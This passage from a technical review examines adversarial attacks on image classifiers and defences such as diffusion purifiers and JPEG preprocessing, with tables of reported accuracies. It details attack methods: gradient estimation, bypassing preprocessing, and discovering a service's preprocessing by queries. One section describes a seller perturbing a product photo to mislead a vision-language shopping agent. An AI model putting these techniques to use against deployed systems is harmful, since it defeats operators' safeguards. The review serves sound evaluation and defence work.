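The average covers targets of very different strength. Five are diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, and the others are a simple averaging filter, Gaussian noise followed by a filter, and JPEG. The attacker also had the exact classifier the purifiers protected. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier does not guarantee success, because attacks computed on weak purifiers did poorly against strong diffusion ones. This result is good evidence that the choice of stand-in purifier matters, but an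 attacker without the classifier would probably succeed less often.

### Can cost to the attacker count as security?

Räber and colleagues say that hard-to-compute gradients don't make a system robust, and that an attacker with enough resources should still get through. But resources are limited in practice, and cryptographers routinely rely on this. With enough time, anyone could break a modern cipher by trying every key. It is therefore legitimate in principle to claim that an attack requires too many resources.

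Doubling the number of denoising steps doubles the work for both the attacker and the operator. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws takes a few thousand times as much computation as purifying one image, and that ratio stays roughly the same however long the purifier runs. Ciphers don't have this limitation, because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user.

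The operator also pays to purify every image, while the attacker pays only for the images they choose to attack. Räber and colleagues found that Lee and Kim's full purifier took over 60 minutes to process 100 images, compared with half a second for the classifier alone. Their attack on the weakened version took 90 minutes of A100 time per image. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, an attacker who needs one image spends $3, but a researcher who tests 5,000 spends $15,000. Attacking the full purifier would cost both of them more. The high cost may therefore deter researchers from testing the defence more than it deters attackers.

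Estimates of the compute needed for an attack also go out of date quickly. The exact gradient seemed impractical in 2022, but by 2026 Du and colleagues were computing it on graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory. The compute needed to attack a purifier directly hardly matters if an attack built against a less compute-intensive purifier transfers to it.

A developer who relies on attacks needing too much computation should therefore state how much computation the attacker may use on each image, on what hardware, and what accuracy remains after the best attack within that limit. Reporting that the gradient could not be computed is not enough, because it doesn't show how much computation an attack would need. A curve of accuracy against computation would be better than a single figure, since it would show whether more computation still helps the attacker. The developer should also report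 how much computation the operator needs per image, and test attacks that transfer from purifiers that need less computation.

### Purifiers from 2026

Randomness increases the computation an attack needs, and it may also provide much of the protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this with an attacker who knows every random draw in advance, and concluded that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove perturbations. One purifier's accuracy fell to 16.8%, according to Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), who quote the result in *PurSAMERE*. No real attacker could predict fresh random numbers, so the test can show where the protection comes from, but it gives a poor estimate of accuracy in use.

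Hoang and colleagues responded with PurSAMERE, a purifier that has no secret randomness. It uses a denoising network to search near the input for a typical image. It adds noise to a candidate, removes the noise with the network, and measures how far the result is from the candidate. It then adjusts the candidate to reduce that distance, using 232 noise levels from coarse to fine. The random numbers are fixed, and the informed attacker knows them.

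The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The search radius is the maximum distance the purifier can move the image, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Search radius | No attack | Unaware PGD | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

With the largest radius, a 200-step attack on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%. The extra steps evidently made little difference, but all the informed attacks used BPDA with the identity. Hoang and colleagues say the purifier is hard to differentiate because it clips values and runs an iterative search. But clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere, and Du and colleagues had no trouble with 1,500 iterative steps once the network was smooth. An exact attack on PurSAMERE looks feasible and wouldn't need EOT.

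The comparison between PurSAMERE and DiffPure is also unequal. Hoang and colleagues list 42.2% for DiffPure, taken from *ADBM*, and label the attack as BPDA with 200 steps and 20 draws. But Lee and Kim measured 81.5% for DiffPure under BPDA, and Du and colleagues measured 80% to 86%, so the 42.2% almost certainly comes from a stronger attack than any used on PurSAMERE. Under BPDA alone, DiffPure would look better than PurSAMERE.

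*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu that makes broad, smooth changes and limits them with a measure of visual similarity. These changes resemble ordinary variation between photographs, so a denoiser tends to keep them, much as JPEG keeps coarse patterns. Under this attack, with 20 draws per step, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10. *TARO* reports that its purifier remained substantially more robust. The 0.0% doesn't replace the 42% from Du and colleagues, because DiffBreak doesn't cap the change to each pixel value. *TARO*'s purifier also withstood images computed against DiffPure, but those images were made without accounting for *TARO*'s purification, so the direct attack is more informative.

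## Preprocessing in deployed systems: does the attacker's ignorance protect?

The informed attackers so far have been researchers who had the defence's code and, in most tests, the classifier's weights as well. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter usually has neither. If real attackers know that little, accuracy against an unaware attacker may better predict how well a defence will work in use, and the tests that broke JPEG, cropping and most of the learned codecs may matter less than they seem.

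### The case for an ignorant attacker

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues present evidence suggesting that attackers get past machine learning with simple, low-effort tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined a phishing detector in live use that was unsure about roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. They call the question of whether anyone has ever used gradients a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can supply.

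*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.

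These are good reasons to doubt that every operator needs a defence, but weaker reasons to test one leniently once an operator has decided to use it. An operator who expects no adversarial images should skip the preprocessing to preserve accuracy on clean images. An operator who does expect them has to consider what the attackers could find out. The lack of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, because an image that gets past a filter may leave no record, and attackers who succeed by cropping or blurring have no reason to try anything harder until a defence stops them.

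The objection also treats computing gradients and knowing about the preprocessing as the same thing. An attacker can know that a service compresses its images and still have no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers this kind of attacker, who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Other attackers have gradients because many companies build on models that anyone can download.

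### What an attacker loses by ignoring the preprocessing

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines. Image pipelines usually include resizing, cropping and compression. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much these steps hinder an attacker who can only submit images and read the returned labels.

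Such an attacker can still estimate a gradient. In HopSkipJump, one of the four attacks they used, the attacker starts from an image x that lies on the boundary between a right and a wrong label, adds small random changes to it, and computes

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b

Here each u_b is a random direction, α is a small step, B is the number of queries, and φ is +1 if the returned label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average points towards the region of wrong labels. The attacker uses it to move along the boundary, gradually approaching the original picture.

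Preprocessing wastes many of the attacker's queries. If a service shrinks a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping the nearest pixel for each position, it discards about 20 of every 21 pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this will keep changing pixels that the classifier never receives.

The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using 5,000 queries per picture.

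| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round pixel values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues emphasise that preprocessing can make an attack up to seven times less effective, based on the increase from 3.6 to 25.5 in the Euclidean length of the change to the image. But for the same change per pixel, Euclidean length grows with the number of pixels, and the larger photograph has 21 times as many. Its root-mean-square change is about 3.7 levels out of 255, compared with 2.4 for the bare classifier. The attacker who ignored the resizing therefore still fooled the system with a faint change.

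Ignorance of the preprocessing hindered targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. With bilinear shrinking, the targeted version of HopSkipJump needed a change of about 27 levels when it ignored the resizing and 7 when it accounted for it.

JPEG gave the oddest result, since adding it seems to have made this system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. An attacker who accounted for JPEG needed a smaller change (1.5) than one attacking the classifier with no preprocessing (3.6). Quantisation may have enlarged the attacker's changes, as in the earlier example where it turned a change of 4 in a coefficient into a change of 16. JPEG may also have left some pictures closer to a wrong label before the attack began.

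### Two ways to account for the preprocessing

For cropping and resizing, the attacker can bypass the preprocessing. They shrink the picture themselves and run an ordinary query attack on the small version, which the service passes to the classifier unchanged because it is already the right size. They then look for the full-size picture z that is closest to the original x and shrinks to the attacked small picture s′:

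minimise ‖z − x‖² subject to t(z) = s′

Resizing is linear, so it can be written as a matrix M, and the answer has a closed form: z = x + M⁺(s′ − s), where s is the small version of the original and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. Suppose each small pixel is the average of four large ones, and the attacker wants to raise it by 4. Raising all four large pixels by 4 gives a perturbation of length 8, while raising just one of them by 16 gives a length of 16. The pseudo-inverse gives the shorter perturbation. With nearest-pixel shrinking, the attacker only has to raise one large pixel by 4, which gives a length of 4. This difference probably explains why the informed attack on bilinear shrinking needed a longer perturbation.

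This doesn't work for JPEG, because its output is limited to a discrete set of pictures and the attack can't move freely among them. Sitawarin and colleagues compress each random query before sending it, so that the attacker doesn't use queries on changes that JPEG would erase. They then carry the gradient estimate back to the original picture through Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG. This approach helped much less for Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues later found that the gradient through their version of Hyperprior was useless, and the same fault may have limited the query attack.

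Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack. This holds for resizing, where the weakest attack that accounted for the preprocessor beat the strongest that ignored it, but not for cropping, where the weakest attack that accounted for it needed a perturbation of length 5.8 and the strongest that ignored it needed only 4.2.

Deployed systems often apply several preprocessing steps in a row, and accounting for them helps the attacker less than it does with a single step. For a chain of shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression at quality 60, the average perturbation length in a targeted attack fell from 283 to 154 when the attacker accounted for the chain. That is still about 22 levels per pixel value, compared with 13 for the same attack on the classifier without preprocessing.

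### Finding out what the preprocessing is

These attacks require the attacker to know which preprocessing the service uses. Sitawarin and colleagues show how to find out by guessing and checking.

The attacker first finds an unstable pair, two images that differ by one level in a single pixel value but get different labels. They start with any two images that get different labels and repeatedly test a mixture of the two. Each time, the mixture replaces whichever image shares its label, so the two grow more alike. This takes about 40 queries. Both images are then so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label.

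Next, the attacker guesses, for example, that the service keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256 by 256 image. They change the outer pixels of both images, which that crop would remove. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same input as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the change probably reaches the classifier and at least one label changes. The attacker repeats the test with different changes until the result is unlikely to be a coincidence, then moves on to the next guess. If the service applies two steps, the attacker can treat the second as part of the classifier, identify the first, and then test guesses about the second.

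Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose it because most models there have their preprocessing listed, which let them check the answers. They sampled ten models at random for each experiment.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
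| Resizing, among sizes and methods in common use | 49 |
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The attack on a single picture uses 5,000 queries, so identifying the preprocessing adds between 1% and 13% to the queries needed for the first picture and none for later ones. A hidden JPEG quality between 50 and 100 has only 51 possible values, which is less than six bits of secrecy.

The method finds only transformations on the attacker's list, so it wouldn't identify an unusual filter or a secret key. It also requires the system to give the same answer every time. If the preprocessing is random, an unstable pair will change labels by itself, and the attacker has to repeat each query many times. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which a little random noise hindered all the query attacks then available, even though preprocessing defences had done poorly against attackers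 with full access. They take this to suggest that query attacks may lag well behind full-access attacks when preprocessing is present.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) had already studied resizing on its own. Several defences existed against images that turn into something else when shrunk. Most were ineffective against an attacker who could only query the system but accounted for the scaling, the defence and the classifier together.

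### Guessing without asking

Some attackers can't query the system at all, so they compute a perturbation on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. Not knowing the preprocessing makes their attacks less effective. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that researchers had often given their adversarial images directly to the target model, without its usual resizing and cropping. With those steps restored, the attacks worked less well.

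An attacker can prepare for preprocessing without knowing exactly what it is. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) tested this on face recognition, where a detector first finds the face and crops the picture around it. Services use different detectors, which crop differently. When the attack's calculation included such transformations, the resulting images transferred better across the detectors tested. However, the perturbations were large. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels would normally mean an error of around 60 levels per pixel value.

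### An agent that reads a web page

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how much guessing helps an attacker. The target is an agent rather than a plain classifier. It is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes pictures and text as input, answers in text, and is free to download. In the main task, the agent sees a web-shop page with five products and has to give the number of the one the user asked for. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time.

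The attacker is a seller who wants the agent to choose the wrong product and can alter only that product's photograph. This attacker is more plausible than most because sellers upload their own photographs, have an obvious motive, and can compute gradients on the open model. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times the usual one. The changes are visible, but two people still classified the altered photographs at least as accurately as the originals.

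The unaware attacker in this study does not know which defence the agent uses but expects the website to process photographs. For each page, Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations using the undefended model and counted only the most damaging one. Five were smooth, broad patterns. They made the other three using EOT over random rescaling, noise, blur and JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95.

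To test whether that preparation helped, they halved the size of each altered photograph, compressed it with JPEG at quality 75, and enlarged it again. Before this treatment, 41 of 60 pages had at least one smooth pattern that made the agent choose the attacker's product. Afterwards, only 2 did. For the perturbations prepared for processing, the count fell from 37 pages to 31. The two kinds differ in other ways, but the attack kept most of its effect when the attacker had a rough idea of what websites do to photographs.

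Lin and colleagues then added defences that preprocess the agent's input. The informed attacker computed the perturbation through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG and two random draws per step for randomised defences. All figures are percentages for the same 60 pages, except for the defences' side effects on the agent, which they measured on 200 unattacked pages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
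|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier (DC-4) | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise (DC-4+) | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

With JPEG, the agent chose correctly on 24 of 60 pages against the unaware attacker and on 5 against the informed one. JPEG helped little even against the unaware attacker. Without any defence, the same perturbations steered the agent to the attacker's product on 43 pages, so it chose correctly on at most 17. JPEG probably helped so little because its quality setting of 60 lies at the edge of the range the attacker had prepared for.

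A second experiment tested the effect of that range directly. The agent answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change every pixel value in the picture by 8/255. When the attacker prepared for qualities of 60 to 95 and the defence compressed at quality 20, accuracy on 126 pictures was 70.6%. Lin and colleagues then added one more perturbation, prepared for qualities of 10 to 95, and accuracy fell to 58.5%. The attacker still didn't know that the defence was JPEG or what quality setting it used.

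Adding another perturbation can only lower the result, since the worst one counts. But at quality 50, close to the original range, adding it lowered the defender's score by less than one point, so most of the drop at quality 20 seems to come from covering the right setting. The 58.5% is still well above the 22.8% the agent scored without a defence. Guessing the family of transformations gave the attacker part of the benefit of full knowledge, but how large a part is unknown because Lin and colleagues report no fully informed attack on the text pictures.

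They also tried to predict which coefficients JPEG would protect. A change of d in a coefficient disappears if

|d| < Q/2 − |r|

where Q is the quantiser and r is the distance from the coefficient to the nearest multiple of Q. In the earlier example, 37 lies 5 above 32 and Q is 16, so any change smaller than 3 disappears. The share of coefficients that met this condition correlated with accuracy under attack, but only weakly (0.19 for the text pictures and 0.26 for the shop pages). Erasing small changes therefore explains only some of JPEG's effect.

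### How the purifiers fared

The diffusion purifiers did much better than JPEG. DC-4 adds noise to the page and removes it with four runs of a diffusion network, using more noise on the regions that the agent's model responds to most. It reduced the agent's clean accuracy as much as JPEG did, but against the informed attacker it kept 57.5%, compared with 8.3% for JPEG. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for DC-4 is wide, from 45% to 70%, but the gap to JPEG is far too large to be due to chance.

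Lin and colleagues mounted a serious attack on the purifiers, computing exact gradients through every denoising step with the same checkpointing technique as Du and colleagues. They still describe the results as upper bounds, and their own checks support this. On 20 pages, they extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 and added a fresh start, which lowered accuracy from 95% to 80% for the purifier with one noise level and from 97.5% to 95% for DC-4.

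The small change in DC-4's result under a longer attack may not hold beyond the 20 pages tested. After the standard 60 steps, DC-4 kept 97.5% on those pages but only 57.5% on all 60 pages, so either the 20 were unusually hard to attack or Lin and colleagues scored them differently. They did not report a longer attack on DC-4+, which had the best result in the table at 80.8%. DC-4+ differs from DC-4 mainly in applying more noise outside the selected regions. Gao and colleagues showed that strong noise makes an attack need more gradient computation, so a longer attack would be most informative on DC-4+.

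Testing only against an unaware attacker would have overstated how well all of these defences work, but by very different amounts. JPEG lost four fifths of its accuracy when the attacker learnt about it, and DC-4 lost a third. We can't predict the size of that loss from accuracy against the unaware attacker. The purifier with one noise level and DC-4+ were four points apart against the unaware attacker and 30 points apart against the informed one.

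### When the attacker acts after compression

All these attackers alter a picture before the system compresses it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compress and decompress a picture with JPEG, add the perturbation, and pass the result to the classifier without compressing it again. The classifier therefore receives C(x) + η instead of the usual C(x + δ), where x is the original picture, C is the compression, and η and δ are the perturbations.

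This is a different threat model, in which the attacker can alter a picture between compression and classification, for instance in storage. Compression can't be expected to remove a change made after it. Evans and colleagues present the setting as typical of social media, but someone who uploads a picture to a site that compresses uploads does not have that access.

The paper claims that compression amplifies attacks "under identical nominal perturbation budgets", but its default budgets differ. FGSM has a budget of 0.01 on the original picture and 0.02 after JPEG. PGD has a budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) and 5 steps on the original, but 0.02 and 10 steps after JPEG. The larger budgets and extra PGD steps should do more damage even if compression has no effect.

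They did run one comparison with equal budgets on an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10 | 38.20 | 28.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.04 | 22.80 | 19.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 10.03 | 8.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

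Accuracy is lower after JPEG compression, by at most about six points. The gap shrinks as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that it widens. The gaps were all under nine points for six adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255. Compression lowers accuracy even without an attack, and these comparisons don't separate that loss from any extra vulnerability. Some of the figures conflict. Accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.03 is 23.4% in the text but 10.03% in a table, the same as the result above for 0.06.

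Their mathematical argument has a similar problem. The margin m is the classifier's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other, and the label changes when m reaches zero. Suppose that moving the picture by a distance d changes the compressed picture by at most L_C·d, and that this changes the margin by at most L_f·L_C·d. The label can't change until that amount reaches m, so the distance r to the nearest wrong label satisfies

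r ≥ m / (L_f · L_C)

Evans and colleagues reverse the inequality, stating that r is at most this large. If the margin is 6 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, the nearest wrong label is at least 3 units away and may be 30. A smaller margin after compression therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that the classifier is easier to fool. The argument also concerns a perturbation that goes through the compression, but the perturbation in their attack does not. JPEG's rounding also jumps at its thresholds, so no finite L_C exists near a threshold.

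On the same ResNet-18, compressing images after an FGSM attack raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, though only against an attacker who ignored the compression. Compressing before the attack gave no such benefit. An operator who relies on compression should therefore apply it immediately before classification and should not count any earlier compression as a defence.

### When results for an unaware attacker are still useful

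Testing a defence against an unaware attacker takes little effort, and a defence that fails can be ruled out. DiffCAP, another purifier that Lin and colleagues tested, kept only 30% against the unaware attacker on 60 pages, about as little as the weakest JPEG settings, so no informed attack was needed to show that it would not protect this agent.

The unaware result also estimates how well a defence will work against people who reuse published adversarial images or run a standard tool without studying the target. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right, most attackers put in no more effort than that. But an attacker can average over common JPEG qualities, sizes and blurs without inside knowledge, so an unaware test should include that attack, as Lin and colleagues' did. Otherwise the test only measures protection against attackers who don't account for preprocessing at all.

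A developer who claims that an attacker's ignorance protects a system has to say what the attacker lacks and why they can't get it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, sorts attackers by whether they can query the system, how detailed its outputs are, and how much suitable data they have. It lists no published attacks for several combinations of these, so a defence may look strong in one of those settings only because nobody has tried to attack it.

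The argument that outsiders can't query the system may be sound for intrusion detection, but it is much harder to make for a public image service, which exists to answer queries. The operator could limit the number of queries. Based on the averages that Sitawarin and colleagues found, though, a limit of 100 would still let an attacker identify a central crop or a JPEG quality. The attacker could also identify the preprocessing from one account and send the adversarial image from another.

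An operator can instead look for suspicious series of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of past queries to recognise when someone is building an adversarial example. It also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade such a defence. Anyone who claims that detection protects a system should therefore test it against an attacker who knows about the detector.

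An operator can at least easily check how hard the preprocessing is to discover. The operator can give an outside tester an ordinary account and no other help, then count the queries the tester needs to identify it. If the tester needs only 70, the operator should plan around the accuracy measured against an informed attacker.

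## Which attacks count as adaptive, and what results earn belief

An operator who plans around a defence's measured accuracy against an informed attacker is relying on the quality of the attack used to measure it. By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence accepted that they should attack it with full knowledge of how it worked. Many still reported far more robustness than their defences had, because they used that knowledge badly.

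### Thirteen defences broken in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They chose each defence to illustrate a different idea and reported results for all of them. They used only techniques that were already well known, yet they showed that every defence was weaker than claimed and reduced the accuracy of several to zero. The inventors of twelve of the defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

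Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all the original papers included adaptive attacks, although they also report that three contained no explicit adaptive test. In the others, they often found that the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table of numbers from a sample of its entries. This resembles total variation minimisation, which Athalye and colleagues had broken by combining BPDA with EOT. ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA with the identity as the substitute, but it handled the randomness by restarting the attack several times instead of averaging the gradient at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it left the classifier with 35% accuracy. Averaging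 the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced this to 15%.

For a version of ME-Net that included adversarial training, the same change reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%. The same network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it easier to fool. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that ME-Net's inventors trained the network on images from their weak BPDA attack, which rarely found the most damaging changes.

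Another of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other pictures in a ratio of 60 to 40 and averages the classifier's outputs over 15 blends. Its inventors added it to an adversarially trained classifier that kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. Accuracy appeared to rise to 63.4% against an unaware attacker and about 57% against an informed one. But the informed attack computed several complete perturbations and then averaged them, and an average of poor perturbations is unlikely to be a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed the gradient through all the blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% without the defence.

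A third defence, the robust sparse Fourier transform, resembles JPEG and keeps only the largest coefficients of an image's cosine transform. Its inventors limited the number of pixels an attacker could change, and tested it only with attacks computed on the classifier without the defence. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits with 55 pixels changed. This should have looked suspicious, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The defence doesn't block gradients, and when Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through it, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence.

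An exact gradient through the whole defence is of limited use if the attack raises the wrong quantity. Asymmetrical adversarial training adds one detector per class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector checks it and can reject it. The original evaluation used an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. It could therefore end up raising the cat detector's score on an image labelled "dog", which only the dog detector would check. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

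### What makes an attack adaptive

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on why the attacker chose it, so the same algorithm can be adaptive against one defence and generic against another. BPDA with the identity was adaptive when Athalye and colleagues used it on JPEG, because they had identified rounding as the obstacle and knew that decompressed images closely match the originals. It was generic against ME-Net, where it addressed the missing gradient but not the randomness.

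The attacks described so far fall into three groups. An unaware attack ignores the preprocessing. A generic informed attack has access to the whole defended system but uses a standard method or one copied from earlier work. For a designed attack, the attacker first works out what would stop the standard methods from working on the particular defence. The table compares generic and designed attacks on five defences, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For LINAC, neither attacker had the key.

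| Defence | Accuracy, generic attack | Accuracy, designed attack | What the designed attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaged the gradient over 40 masks |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Passed the gradient through the blending |
| Fifty rounds of JPEG | 67.9% | 7.1% | Took the gradient through one round instead of fifty |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | about 42% | Took the exact gradient through every step instead of using the identity |
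| LINAC | 75.6% | 35.3% | Trained a bypass instead of guessing keys |

The difference ranges from 13 to 61 percentage points, so a reader can't correct a generic result by subtracting a standard margin. No single attack method would have worked for all five defences, because using the exact gradient fixed the attack on DiffPure but made the attack on repeated JPEG fail.

Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving a fixed list of attacks, however long, is therefore poor evidence of robustness. They recommend keeping attacks simple, as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and adding a component only when something simpler has failed. When a simple attack fails, the tester has fewer possible causes to investigate.

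A developer who claims an adaptive attack should explain what would have stopped the usual attack, what they changed in response, and how much difference the change made. If the adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, it is probably a poor attack. Mixup Inference showed this warning sign, since its developers' adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only about six points more than an attack that ignored the defence.

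### AutoAttack as a minimum

AutoAttack is the usual generic test. It runs four attacks at fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four. Three of the attacks use the classifier's gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only its outputs. Since nobody tunes AutoAttack to a particular defence, different groups get comparable results and a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. It is a good minimum test, because failing it is enough to show that a defence doesn't work.

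Preprocessing can easily interfere with AutoAttack. Its gradient attacks use the defended system's gradient, so a rounding step with a derivative of zero stops them. A random transformation gives them a different gradient at every step. Square Attack uses no gradients, but randomness also hinders attacks that rely only on outputs. Carlini and colleagues noted in the 2019 guide that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

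AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure. AutoAttack's developers had also tested it on four of the thirteen defences from 2020. It only partly succeeded against two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images, because it searches for images that are misclassified without checking whether they also get past the detector.

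A fair comparison between a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier uses the strongest known attack on each. AutoAttack is well suited to adversarially trained classifiers, which usually have informative gradients, but much less suited to purifiers, so using it on both favours the purifier.

### Signs of a weak attack

In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed errors in published tests. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check and that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one. The checks are most useful for finding faults in the attack.

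Accuracy should fall as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, the attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker can replace it with a picture of something else. With a budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

One of the thirteen defences broke this rule. It used an ensemble of networks and error-correcting codes, and its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of half the pixel range, where guessing gives 10%. They took the steep fall in accuracy at smaller budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of logarithms and similar functions made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the chain, changed the loss and restarted the attack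 several times. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) then fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

If doubling the number of attack steps still lowers the classifier's accuracy, the original attack hadn't converged. Carlini and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. They see little reason to assume that an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

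However, an attack that has finished may still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an ensemble whose members were trained to disagree about the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01, they took the attack used by the ensemble's inventors and improved it one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
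| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three random starts | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who checked only the number of steps would have reported 10% accuracy. The different attack worked in the opposite direction from PGD, starting with a heavily altered image that the classifier already got wrong and moving it back towards the original while keeping it near the boundary between right and wrong labels. CRDR's accuracy also levelled off under longer attacks, but the ensemble's result shows that a different attack might lower it further.

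An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so a gradient attack should be at least as effective as a gradient-free one. If it isn't, the defence is probably masking gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 700 of 1,000 images and a gradient-free attack succeeds on 500. If the gradient attack failed on 200 of those 500, it is missing adversarial images that exist, even though it succeeded on more images overall.

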